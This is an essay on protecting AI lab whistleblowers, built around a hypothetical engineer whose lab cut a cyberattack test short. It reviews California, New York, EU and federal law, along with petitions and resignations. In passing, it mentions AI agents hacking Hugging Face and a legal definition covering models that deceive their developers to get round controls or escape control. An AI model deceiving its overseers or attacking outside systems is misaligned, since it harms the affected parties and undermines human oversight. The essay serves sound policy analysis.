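The best argument for reporting inside the company first is that people there can fix the problem. A senior manager could postpone the engineer's launch with one message, and a colleague might clear up a misunderstanding in five minutes, before she makes a false accusation or the lab faces an investigation. Her logs would also stay on the company's systems.

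There is some evidence that internal reporting works elsewhere. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than a thousand American companies. Companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer serious lawsuits. This association may not be causal, because well-run companies may be better both at obeying the law and at persuading staff to report. AIWI also cites a survey in which a third of companies that had lost money to misconduct uncovered more than 80 percent of the losses through their whistleblowing channels. However, EQS, which ran the survey, sells hotline software, and financial losses are easier to notice than two weeks of skipped testing.

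### Objections, and how far a lab can answer them

The people who run an internal channel work for the company. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to avoid internal channels in general, especially where company lawyers handle the reports, because those lawyers must act in the company's interest. AIWI also points out that OpenAI's policy contains no assurance that the company won't claim attorney-client privilege over discussions of a report. Privilege keeps communications with lawyers out of court, so an employee suing over her dismissal might not be able to see what the company's lawyers said about her complaint.

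Labs can reply that a company often benefits from hearing about a problem before customers or regulators do, but this is least true when the problem is a decision that leaders made knowingly for commercial reasons. OpenAI has moved its hotline from Legal to Compliance, which helps a little, but sending reports to someone outside the company who answers to independent directors would help much more.

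Even an independent channel usually leads to the board, and the board may be weak. Most of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 lost their seats within days, and their successors probably remember that. Reporting to the board still helps, because directors who have read that the test stopped on day six can't later claim that nobody told them. If they do nothing, the engineer also has a stronger reason to report outside the company. That only helps if she is free to do so, and with only an internal channel, everything would depend on the board's courage.

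Anonymity is hard to keep in a small team, and no software can hide that only four people read the engineer's job logs. A lab could protect her by having a director request the records of every major safety test from the past year, so that nobody could tell which one had prompted the request, though a full review takes time. The four could also report together, but she may not know the others well enough to ask them.

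AIWI also raises the risk of retaliation. It reports that 95 percent of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported internally. That sounds damning, but it means little unless one knows how many whistleblowers start inside. AIWI says that about three-quarters of successful SEC whistleblowers did. If the same were true of all whistleblowers, internal reporters would face roughly six times the risk of the others:

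(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3

But the project that published Veeneman's article claims that 95 percent of all whistleblowers report internally first. If so, they suffer only their proportionate share of the retaliation, and reporting internally is as risky as going outside. Neither figure comes from AI companies, and people who win awards are an unusual group. Still, internal reporting probably carries some extra risk, since a company can't punish someone it doesn't know about.

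A promise not to retaliate may not help much either. AIWI warns that internal policies usually create no enforceable rights unless they explicitly say so. Staff will also judge the promise partly by what happens to colleagues. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in 2026 warned of a chilling effect on remaining staff, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). OpenAI denies that it punished them for raising concerns.

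A recent dispute at Google DeepMind's British operation shows how slowly a company may act on an internal complaint. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist, found that his confidentiality agreement barred him from ever criticising Google. He says he raised this in a formal disclosure in September 2026, apparently to the company, and that nothing changed. He resigned in October over Google's military work and published the clause on the 21st, the same day another departing employee described hers to the BBC. Nine days later a Google executive told staff that the company wouldn't enforce it against people who leave, as IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports. Publicity seems to have brought about in days a change that the internal complaint had not in weeks, though Google may already have been reviewing the clause, and a complaint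 about a contract is different from one about a dangerous model.

The engineer should therefore report inside the company first but not wait indefinitely. She could ask in writing for an answer before the release and decide beforehand whom she will tell if the lab neither restarts the test nor explains why it stopped.

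## Reporting to governments, and what the law protects

If the lab neither restarts the cyberattack test nor explains why it stopped, the engineer could take her concern to a government. Whether her employer may punish her depends on what she reports, where she works and which official she tells. Most whistleblower statutes protect only reports of illegal conduct, and many of the dangers that worry lab staff involve no illegal conduct.

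The 2024 signatories complained about this gap. Lawmakers can close it by making the dangerous conduct illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law covers it, or by protecting reports of serious danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. California has done some of both.

### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which Kodama and Chen reproduce, applies to employees in every industry. It protects an employee who takes information to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over her, or to a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. She needs reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal rule. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong, and even if finding such problems is her job. The section also bars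 an employer from punishing her because it believes she "may disclose" something. If she wins in court, she can recover damages and legal fees, and the employer may owe a civil penalty of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a frontier lab.

Section 1102.5 did little for safety staff before SB 53 made large developers' frameworks binding. Kodama and Chen point out that any California-based employee can now rely on it when reporting that her lab has broken its published framework or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

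The engineer therefore doesn't need to belong to a safety team. The missing fourteen days of testing give her reasonable cause to suspect a violation, even if the lab can later account for them.

This arrangement is weak because it depends on what the lab chose to promise. If the framework mentioned only "appropriate testing before major releases", an employee would have little to report. A lab can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes any material change and the reasons for it within thirty days. This gives labs an incentive to make vague promises, since precise ones give their staff more to report.

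### What SB 53 adds for safety staff

SB 53 also has its own whistleblower clause, part of which applies even when no law has been broken. A "covered employee" may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety that results from a "catastrophic risk", or any violation of SB 53's frontier AI provisions. How much this protects depends on how the law defines those two quoted terms.

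A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading its developer's or user's control, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. If an employee learns that a chatbot has encouraged several vulnerable users to harm themselves, that isn't a catastrophic risk under this definition, however serious it is, because the users are harmed in separate incidents.

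The engineer might also struggle to meet the danger test, because two missing weeks of testing leave the model's danger unknown but aren't evidence that it is dangerous. She would have a much better case if the first six days had shown the model breaking into well-defended systems. Otherwise she should report the broken promise, which is a violation whatever the model can do.

SB 53 covers employees who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents, and it defines four types of incident. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, death or injury from a loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. A researcher who studies deceptive models is clearly covered and a recruiter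 who overhears managers agreeing to bury a test result clearly isn't, but it is less certain whether the engineer is covered.

Earlier drafts of the bill also covered contractors and unpaid advisers. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. "Illusion" is too strong for the engineer, who can rely on section 1102.5 because her lab broke a binding promise. It fairly describes the position of a contractor who sees a grave but lawful danger, since neither section clearly protects her.

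SB 53 also requires large developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. Employees need only a good-faith belief, which is a lower standard than for a report to the state. The company must update the person who reported each month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any who are accused in the report. This partly addresses the problem of managers deciding what the board sees, but a quarterly update could come too late if a launch is ten days away.

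A covered employee whose lab punishes her can sue, and can ask the court to restore her job while the case continues. The court may award legal fees if she wins.

### The European Union

Since August 2026 the EU Whistleblower Directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It covers a much wider group of people than SB 53 does, including former workers, job applicants, shareholders, the self-employed, contractors' staff and colleagues who help someone report. To be protected, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true when she reported it. She may report inside the company or go straight to a competent authority, which must normally acknowledge the report within seven days and give feedback within three months. National law sets the remedies, so they vary between member states.

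The Directive still concerns breaches of law, though its definition of a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule while obeying its wording. The EU's code of practice for AI developers also protects reports that involve no breach of law. Its signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from their models, as long as the person acquired it through work for the signatory and has reasonable grounds to believe it. The promise seems to cover outside evaluators as well as employees. Kodama and Chen quote a list of forbidden responses that includes dismissal, legal action and "negative evaluations". Negative evaluations include the low ratings that OpenAI's policy doesn't rule out.

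However, Meta never signed the code, and the labs that did made this promise to the European Commission, not to their staff. An employee could complain to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but she probably couldn't sue based on the code alone.

Kodama and Chen explain that the Directive's enforceable protection covers employees whose contracts come under EU law, so a researcher in a lab's Paris office would have it but the engineer in California would not. She could still use the AI Office's online tool, which opened in November 2025 and lets people report anonymously and answer follow-up questions. But section 1102.5 refers to state and federal law, so her lab could argue that it doesn't cover a report about a European rule. She would be safer reporting the same facts to California's Attorney General as a breach of SB 53.

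### New York, Illinois and Britain

New York's frontier law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as largely similar to SB 53, but with more detailed frameworks and incident reports due within 72 hours instead of 15 days. It does not appear to copy SB 53's whistleblower clause.

New York staff may need AI-specific whistleblower protection less than Californians do, because New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, is broader and already covers dangers that break no law. It protects current and former employees, and some independent contractors, who report an activity that they reasonably believe either breaks a law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". They must make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, except in cases such as an imminent and serious danger.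 Remedies include reinstatement, back pay and, for malicious conduct, punitive damages.

Gitau and colleagues name Illinois among the states that have passed or are considering laws on AI safety, disclosure or discrimination. There too, the general Whistleblower Act is the more useful protection, whatever the state's newer AI legislation adds. Since January 2025 the act has covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as well as reports of illegality.

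Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and British law also lets workers make protected disclosures about a likely danger to anyone's health or safety. If an employer dismisses a worker for making one, an employment tribunal can award unlimited compensation. Reporting outside the company is easiest when the recipient is on an official list of regulators. Britain has no single AI regulator, so a DeepMind researcher worried about a model's cyberattack skills would have to work out which existing body, if any, covers the subject.

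These general laws show that it is not unusual to protect reports of dangers that break no law. There are already decades of American case law on the phrase "substantial and specific danger", from disputes between federal agencies and their employees.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal whistleblower statute is written for AI labs, but some existing laws will protect some reports by their employees once the labs list on the stock market. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. It might protect the engineer if she reported that a prospectus described the lab's testing falsely, but it would not protect her if she reported a danger that the lab had fully disclosed to investors.

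The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of the gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it on 15 May 2025 as S.1792, and the House version is H.R.3460. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a problem the bill covers.

The first is an "AI security vulnerability". The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes this as a failure or lapse that could let someone steal, hack or otherwise acquire AI technology. William Saunders testified that hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have got past access controls, which would easily qualify. The second is an "AI violation", meaning either a breach of federal law in developing or using AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger.

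Reports could go to the Attorney General, a regulator or law enforcement agency, any member or committee of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority to deal with the problem. According to congress.wiki's unofficial summary, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a worker who suffers retaliation complains to the Department of Labor and can sue in federal court if the department doesn't act. She could win reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. Gitau and colleagues give the time limit as six years from the retaliation or three years from learning the relevant facts, whichever is later, with a maximum of ten years.

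### "Failure to appropriately respond"

Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which no other federal whistleblower law contains. Under the older wording that protects federal employees, a worker must show that she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger. Under the bill, she would also have to address whether her employer responded appropriately. The bill doesn't define an appropriate response, and Gitau and colleagues expect years of litigation before courts settle what it means. Until then, an employer could point to almost any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the worker had no protection.

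Suppose the engineer tells a vice president that the first six days of testing produced alarming results. The vice president replies that the launch team has "reviewed the findings and accepted the remaining risk". The engineer then writes to a senator, and the lab fires her. The lab's lawyers would use the reply as evidence that the lab had responded to her warning.

The bill requires only a reasonable belief, so she wouldn't have to prove that the response was inadequate, just that a sensible person in her place could have thought so. That makes the double burden lighter than Gitau and colleagues suggest. Another, possibly worse, difficulty arises when an employee reports a danger that nobody else has noticed, because the company hasn't yet had a chance to respond. On a literal reading she has no failure to report, so her first warning to her manager might have no protection, although that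 is the warning the law should most encourage.

The disputed words have some merit, because they spare a lab from a lawsuit over a danger that it fixed promptly and direct attention to companies that did nothing. They were probably deliberate, since Office of Sen. Chris Coons' *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) describes the bill as covering "failures to respond to substantial dangers". Gitau and colleagues allow that the drafting may have been innocent. But deleting the words would do responsible companies almost no harm, because a lab that fixed a problem promptly has little reason to punish the person who found it.

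### Evaluators, state law and the press

An outside evaluator may have no protection under the bill. Researchers at independent organisations such as METR often test a lab's model through a partnership, not as the lab's employees or contractors. They may find that the lab published only the flattering results or misled a regulator. The lab could respond by cutting off their access or pressing their organisation to take them off the project. Gitau and colleagues want the bill to cover anyone to whom a company grants access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any company whose contract lets it influence that person's work.

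Congress has had to fix a similar gap before. After it passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of the listed company. Congress amended the act in 2010 to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also covers contractors' employees. Without a clear definition, AI evaluators could spend years arguing over whether they are covered.

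The bill also leaves out violations of state law, which matters because states have written most of the AI safety rules. If the engineer told a senator only that her lab had broken its framework, she would be reporting a breach of SB 53, and the bill wouldn't protect her. She would also have to show a danger, and would face the difficulties over the lab's response. Gitau and colleagues propose adding state laws about AI and allowing reports to state regulators.

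They would also extend the bill to people who go public when other routes have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

Its penalties are also weak, because a company that retaliated would owe the worker compensation but no fine. Gitau and colleagues suggest a fine of up to 1 percent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, that would be up to $50 million, which would matter more to a lab than paying one employee double back pay.

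### The unanimous-consent attempt

The US Senate referred the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions on the day Grassley introduced it. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, so he couldn't move the bill forward himself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter that 22 whistleblower and AI groups sent to Bill Cassidy, who chairs the committee that received the bill. Cassidy's committee did not advance it.

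In late September 2026 Grassley tried to bypass the committee by asking the full Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent. A single senator can block such a request, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs* explains in its report on a different bill. The Legal 500 reported the attempt but named no objector. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the request evidently failed or lapsed.

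*US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (News, 2026) reported a similar episode that month, in which Rand Paul, a Republican, objected to a bill by John Kennedy that would have required AI developers to install an emergency shutdown mechanism. Paul thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements. That is an argument against regulating products, and we can't infer from it how he would treat a bill about dismissals.

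Other AI legislation was also stuck. On 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan safety bill before the November elections.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. The last realistic way to pass the whistleblower bill would be to attach its text to a larger bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists several chip-export bills that lawmakers were trying to attach to the annual defence bill, and the whistleblower bill isn't among them.

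In the next Congress the Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Three of the bill's five original Senate co-sponsors are Democrats, so somebody will probably reintroduce it. That would be a good opportunity to make the changes Gitau and colleagues suggest.

### The engineer under each regime

The table covers the case where the engineer reports the six-day test to a government and her lab then dismisses her. The New York and EU rows show what would change if she did the same job there.

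| Regime | Does it cover her? | Is the six-day test reportable? | Who may receive it? | Possible remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | Yes | Yes, as a breach of SB 53 | Any government agency, or someone inside with authority to act | Damages, legal fees, civil penalty of up to $10,000 |
| California, SB 53's own clause | Doubtful | Yes, as a breach; as a danger only with alarming results | Attorney General, a federal authority, or a manager or covered colleague with authority to act | Early court order, legal fees |
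| New York, section 740 | Yes, if she worked there | Probably, especially after RAISE takes effect | A public body, normally after she has tried to tell the employer | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
| EU Directive | Yes, if EU law governed her contract | Yes, if she reasonably suspects a breach of the AI Act | National authorities or the AI Office | Varies by member state |
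| Federal bill, if passed | Yes | Uncertain; she would need a danger and a poor response | Federal agencies, members of Congress, or someone inside with authority to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

Her best protection in California is the oldest and most general law, which applies only because SB 53 made her lab's promise a legal duty.

### Whether federal pre-emption would remove these protections

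Congress can pre-empt, or override, state laws on a subject. The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want it to do so for AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't repeal a state law by itself, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

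The administration can also discourage states from passing new protections. A Utah bill, HB 286, would have given whistleblowers at frontier developers a right to sue. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. It had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it then died in the state Senate.

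The most important pending proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law.

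Section 1102.5 should therefore survive, since it applies to every employer. SB 53's whistleblower clause is a little less likely to survive because it applies only to frontier developers. It isn't a rule about audits or incident reports, but a lab could argue that the duty to run an anonymous channel concerns risk transparency. Lawyers would also dispute whether an obligation that predates the act is "new".

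An indirect effect could matter more. Section 1102.5 protects the engineer because SB 53 makes it illegal for her lab to break its framework. If Congress cancelled that duty without a similar replacement, the whistleblower law would remain but she would no longer have a violation to report. The FRONTIER Act would create federal duties, and section 1102.5 also covers breaches of federal statutes. She would lose nothing if the federal duty required labs to keep the promises in their frameworks, but a narrower duty could leave her worse off. A federal duty would also help her in one way, because breaking it would count as an AI violation under the federal whistleblower bill.

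The threat has receded since the elections. In November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws less protective than the federal one, though the full text has not appeared. Lau and colleagues say Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. Whistleblower protections could still become part of a bargain. Broadband Breakfast, in its article on the trade group, asked whether the industry might accept them, or audits or incident reporting, in return for pre-emption.

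### Whether regulators can use a technical report

A protected report helps the public only if the official who receives it can understand it and act on it. Most lawyers would not understand the engineer's job logs. To interpret them, an investigator would have to identify the version of the framework in force, match each logged run to a promised test, and check whether another team had run the remaining tests elsewhere. A capable investigator could do this in a few days with the lab's records, but might not know which records to request without the engineer's help.

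The employee can make the investigator's job easier by writing a single page that quotes the lab's promise, states what the logs show, and names the document that would settle the matter, such as the full list of runs from every machine. The investigator can then ask the lab for that document, which avoids much of the technical difficulty. A report that a model's test results imply a serious danger is harder to simplify, because the investigator would have to judge the science.

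In California, the whistleblower clause directs reports to the Attorney General, while the state's emergency office receives the labs' incident reports and their summaries of risk from internal use. SB 53 lets the two offices share information, which could be valuable if a lab's summary reported no serious cyberattack risk but the engineer's logs showed alarming results, because the two documents together would reveal more than either alone. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from the state's public records law, so a journalist couldn't obtain the attack scenarios through a records request.

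No figures are available yet on how many reports have arrived. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an annual report with anonymised totals for covered employees. There seems to be no public count for the AI Office's tool. The totals may well be small, because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission's 25,000 tips a year come from a whole economy. A small AI unit could handle a few dozen reports if it employed people who had run such tests themselves, but it would have to compete with the labs' salaries to recruit them.

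The AI Office has the strongest formal powers. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. No US federal agency has general responsibility for the safety of frontier models, so the engineer would probably have to choose between the Justice Department, a consumer protection regulator and a member of Congress. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents using members' contacts in industry and government. A caucus cannot compel a lab to answer, but committees can, and the incoming Democratic chairs have promised to use their subpoenas.

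Few of these bodies could act before her lab's launch. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a bill, not yet passed, that would create a power to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day. SB 53 provides for fines only after a violation and has no procedure for postponing a release. If the engineer sends her page to the Attorney General ten days before the launch, the state might eventually fine the lab for cutting the test short, but customers would probably already have the model.

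## Warning the public

If California's Attorney General can't act within ten days, the engineer could tell a newspaper that her lab cut a twenty-day cyberattack test to six days. Many people at AI companies have already spoken publicly about the dangers of their work, and reporters tend to call all of them whistleblowers. Most gave opinions, and very few revealed confidential information. It is much easier to defend a right to give opinions than a right to reveal confidential information.

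### Opinions, confidential facts and resignations

An opinion about risk is a judgement that an outsider could also reach. If the engineer writes that labs should test every new model for a month, readers learn what someone in her job believes, and they can weigh her reasons without seeing anything secret.

Outsiders can't work out a confidential fact for themselves. No independent expert could deduce from the lab's published report, for example, that the test stopped on day six. An employee who revealed it would normally break a contract, and the California statutes that protect reports to officials don't protect reports to the press.

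An employee who resigns publicly may also voice an opinion, disclose a confidential fact, or do neither. Giving up a job is good evidence that they are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right. The lab also loses someone who might have noticed the next problem.

### Testimony to the Senate in 2024

In September 2024, four insiders testified under oath to a Senate subcommittee. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2024) lists them as William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and former employees of Google and Meta. Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, contrasted them with the executives who had testified before, saying those executives always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying".

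Toner mostly gave opinions. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she told the senators that the public wrongly treated human-level AI as science fiction or marketing, while many of the scientists building it expected it within twenty years, and some within three. She also said that at some companies the launch date determines how much safety work gets done, and that her time on OpenAI's board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". She gave no examples from the board's meetings, so the senators couldn't check her reasoning.

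Saunders was more specific. Besides the security weaknesses at OpenAI, he described the Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways to control AI systems more capable than people. He said its leaders and many key researchers resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed, a problem one of the leaders had already complained about publicly. The security weaknesses were probably confidential, though Saunders didn't say so. He described them in the past tense and didn't hint at how to exploit them, so his description would have been of little use to a thief. If the weaknesses had still existed, he should have told officials in private.

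Saunders had already tried to influence legislation that summer, when he and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that they were "disappointed but not surprised" by OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). The governor vetoed the bill in September. The following May, Hawley co-sponsored the federal whistleblower bill, which would provide some of the legal protection Saunders had asked the senators for. Hawley might have co-sponsored it without the hearing.

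### The July 2026 petition

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, more than 1,100 AI company employees published the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that automated AI research could speed up progress until nobody could understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" that research. They did not ask for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out.

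The number of signatories depends on the date of the count. A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous, including 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The petition's own site showed 1,171 a day later, and Willison quotes a total of 1,324 from the beginning of August.

The petition disclosed no confidential facts, and it was hardly a protest against the signatories' employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed it. Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Joshua Achiam, who had attacked the 2024 letter because it would let staff reveal confidential information, signed this one. Even so, 267 of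 the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names. Some may only have wanted to avoid attention online, but nearly a quarter is a high proportion for a petition that a chief executive had signed.

The companies responded warmly but promised little. OpenAI posted that AI development might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it, according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google said it was committed to developing AI safely, Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. The petition probably had more effect on its signatories. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Employees who had worried privately could now see that hundreds of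 colleagues agreed.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had signed the petition as an Anthropic employee. He worked on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he had moved to Anthropic only in May because he believed it was more open about safety. He raised his concerns with his bosses there and considered a safety role before deciding to leave.

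He announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. The Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade* reproduces much of what he wrote. He said that AI's developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out, and that executives and senior researchers who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private. He thought many OpenAI staff hadn't grasped the stakes, while Anthropic understood them but felt it had to race in case someone less careful got there first. He also thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that he called both companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, but not fake.

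Coxon released no test results, documents or launch dates. He came closest to revealing a confidential fact when he described private conversations, and he named nobody. His posts are good evidence of what people at the labs believe, but much weaker evidence that the belief is true, since people can't learn whether humanity will survive the decade by working on pretraining.

Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, soon confirmed part of the account. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning a way to ensure that AI far more capable than people acts as people intend. This remark is more useful than his percentage, which is a personal estimate, because it describes work he knows well. Stanciuc calls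 him an executive who leads alignment science, but the petition listed him that July as Alignment Stress-Testing Lead, which sounds like a narrower job.

Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press, and Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development. The Irish Times reported that Altman told staff the same week that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. That Saturday Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him. Coxon probably made the leaders speak sooner and more plainly than they would have otherwise, but he was not the only influence. Altman had already talked to White House officials in July about pacing development, and the Hugging Face attack had alarmed many researchers.

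On 5 October, Jacob Coxon testified to New York City Council. "We do not know how to control any AI system yet," he said, calling for a slowdown in frontier development, according to The Business Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*. His reported testimony, like his posts, consisted of opinions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sent representatives to the same hearing after the council speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them. One bill before the council would give whistleblowers a share of any penalties AI companies paid because of their reports.

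The federal response has been slower. In September six chief executives signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, still described new federal limits on AI as something for the next Congress to attempt.

### Staff organising across the labs

After the Hugging Face attack, employees at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind met to discuss what to do, according to The Irish Times. Coxon's resignation set off more talks in encrypted chats and at private dinners, which also included researchers at Meta. One group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced the group, encouraged people who weren't resigning to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

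That leverage is considerable. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. An OpenAI spokesperson said the technology's rapid advance drove the company's policy, and both explanations may be partly true. But this leverage belongs mainly to a few elite researchers, not to people like the engineer.

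Organising across companies could also help someone in the engineer's position. A colleague at another lab might tell her whether stopping a test early is normal, without knowing which test she meant. But a coalition would be in a difficult position if she sent it the job logs. The companies reportedly worry that an agreement to slow down together could break competition law, and employees of rival labs sharing confidential test data would raise further legal problems. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, while many of their colleagues were criticising the company online.

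### Three ethical accounts

The ethical literature on whistleblowing developed around cases of defective cars and unsafe engineering, where the danger was usually easier to establish. To see how it applies to AI, suppose the engineer's lab had run the full twenty days. The results are ambiguous, and she thinks there is a 2 percent chance that criminals will use the model to cause a disaster that kills 5,000 people. The lab's framework allows the release. The lab's published report is vague but contains nothing false, and nobody has broken a law.

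The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test in *Ethical Responsibilities of Engineers in Large Organizations* (1981), an article about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. On his account an employee may go public if:

- the product will do serious and considerable harm to the public;
- she has reported her concern to her superiors; and
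- having got no satisfaction, she has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board.

She has a duty to go public only if she also has documents that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right, and strong evidence that publicity will prevent the harm. De George concluded that Ford's engineers had no such duty.

Read literally, his test would forbid the engineer to speak, because the model will probably do no harm. That can't be right for very large risks. A 2 percent chance of 5,000 deaths amounts to 100 expected deaths, which is more than most defective products cause. If the test counted both the size and the likelihood of a harm, she could speak once the board had turned her down. She still wouldn't be obliged to, since ambiguous results won't convince everyone and a news story might not stop the launch.

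De George's test is also too generous, because it requires documented evidence for a duty to blow the whistle but not for permission. An employee with only a hunch could therefore publish her employer's secrets once she had exhausted the company's internal channels. A hunch seems enough for voicing an opinion, but someone who reveals confidential facts should have evidence that others can check.

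Sissela Bok's 1980 essay separates three elements of whistleblowing, each with its own obligations. The whistleblower dissents from a decision, breaches loyalty to colleagues, and accuses particular people of being responsible. As a dissenter, she should check her facts. As a member of the organisation, she should try other routes first, unless there is no time or the organisation would silence her. As an accuser, she should be fair to the accused and, where possible, make the accusation under her own name.

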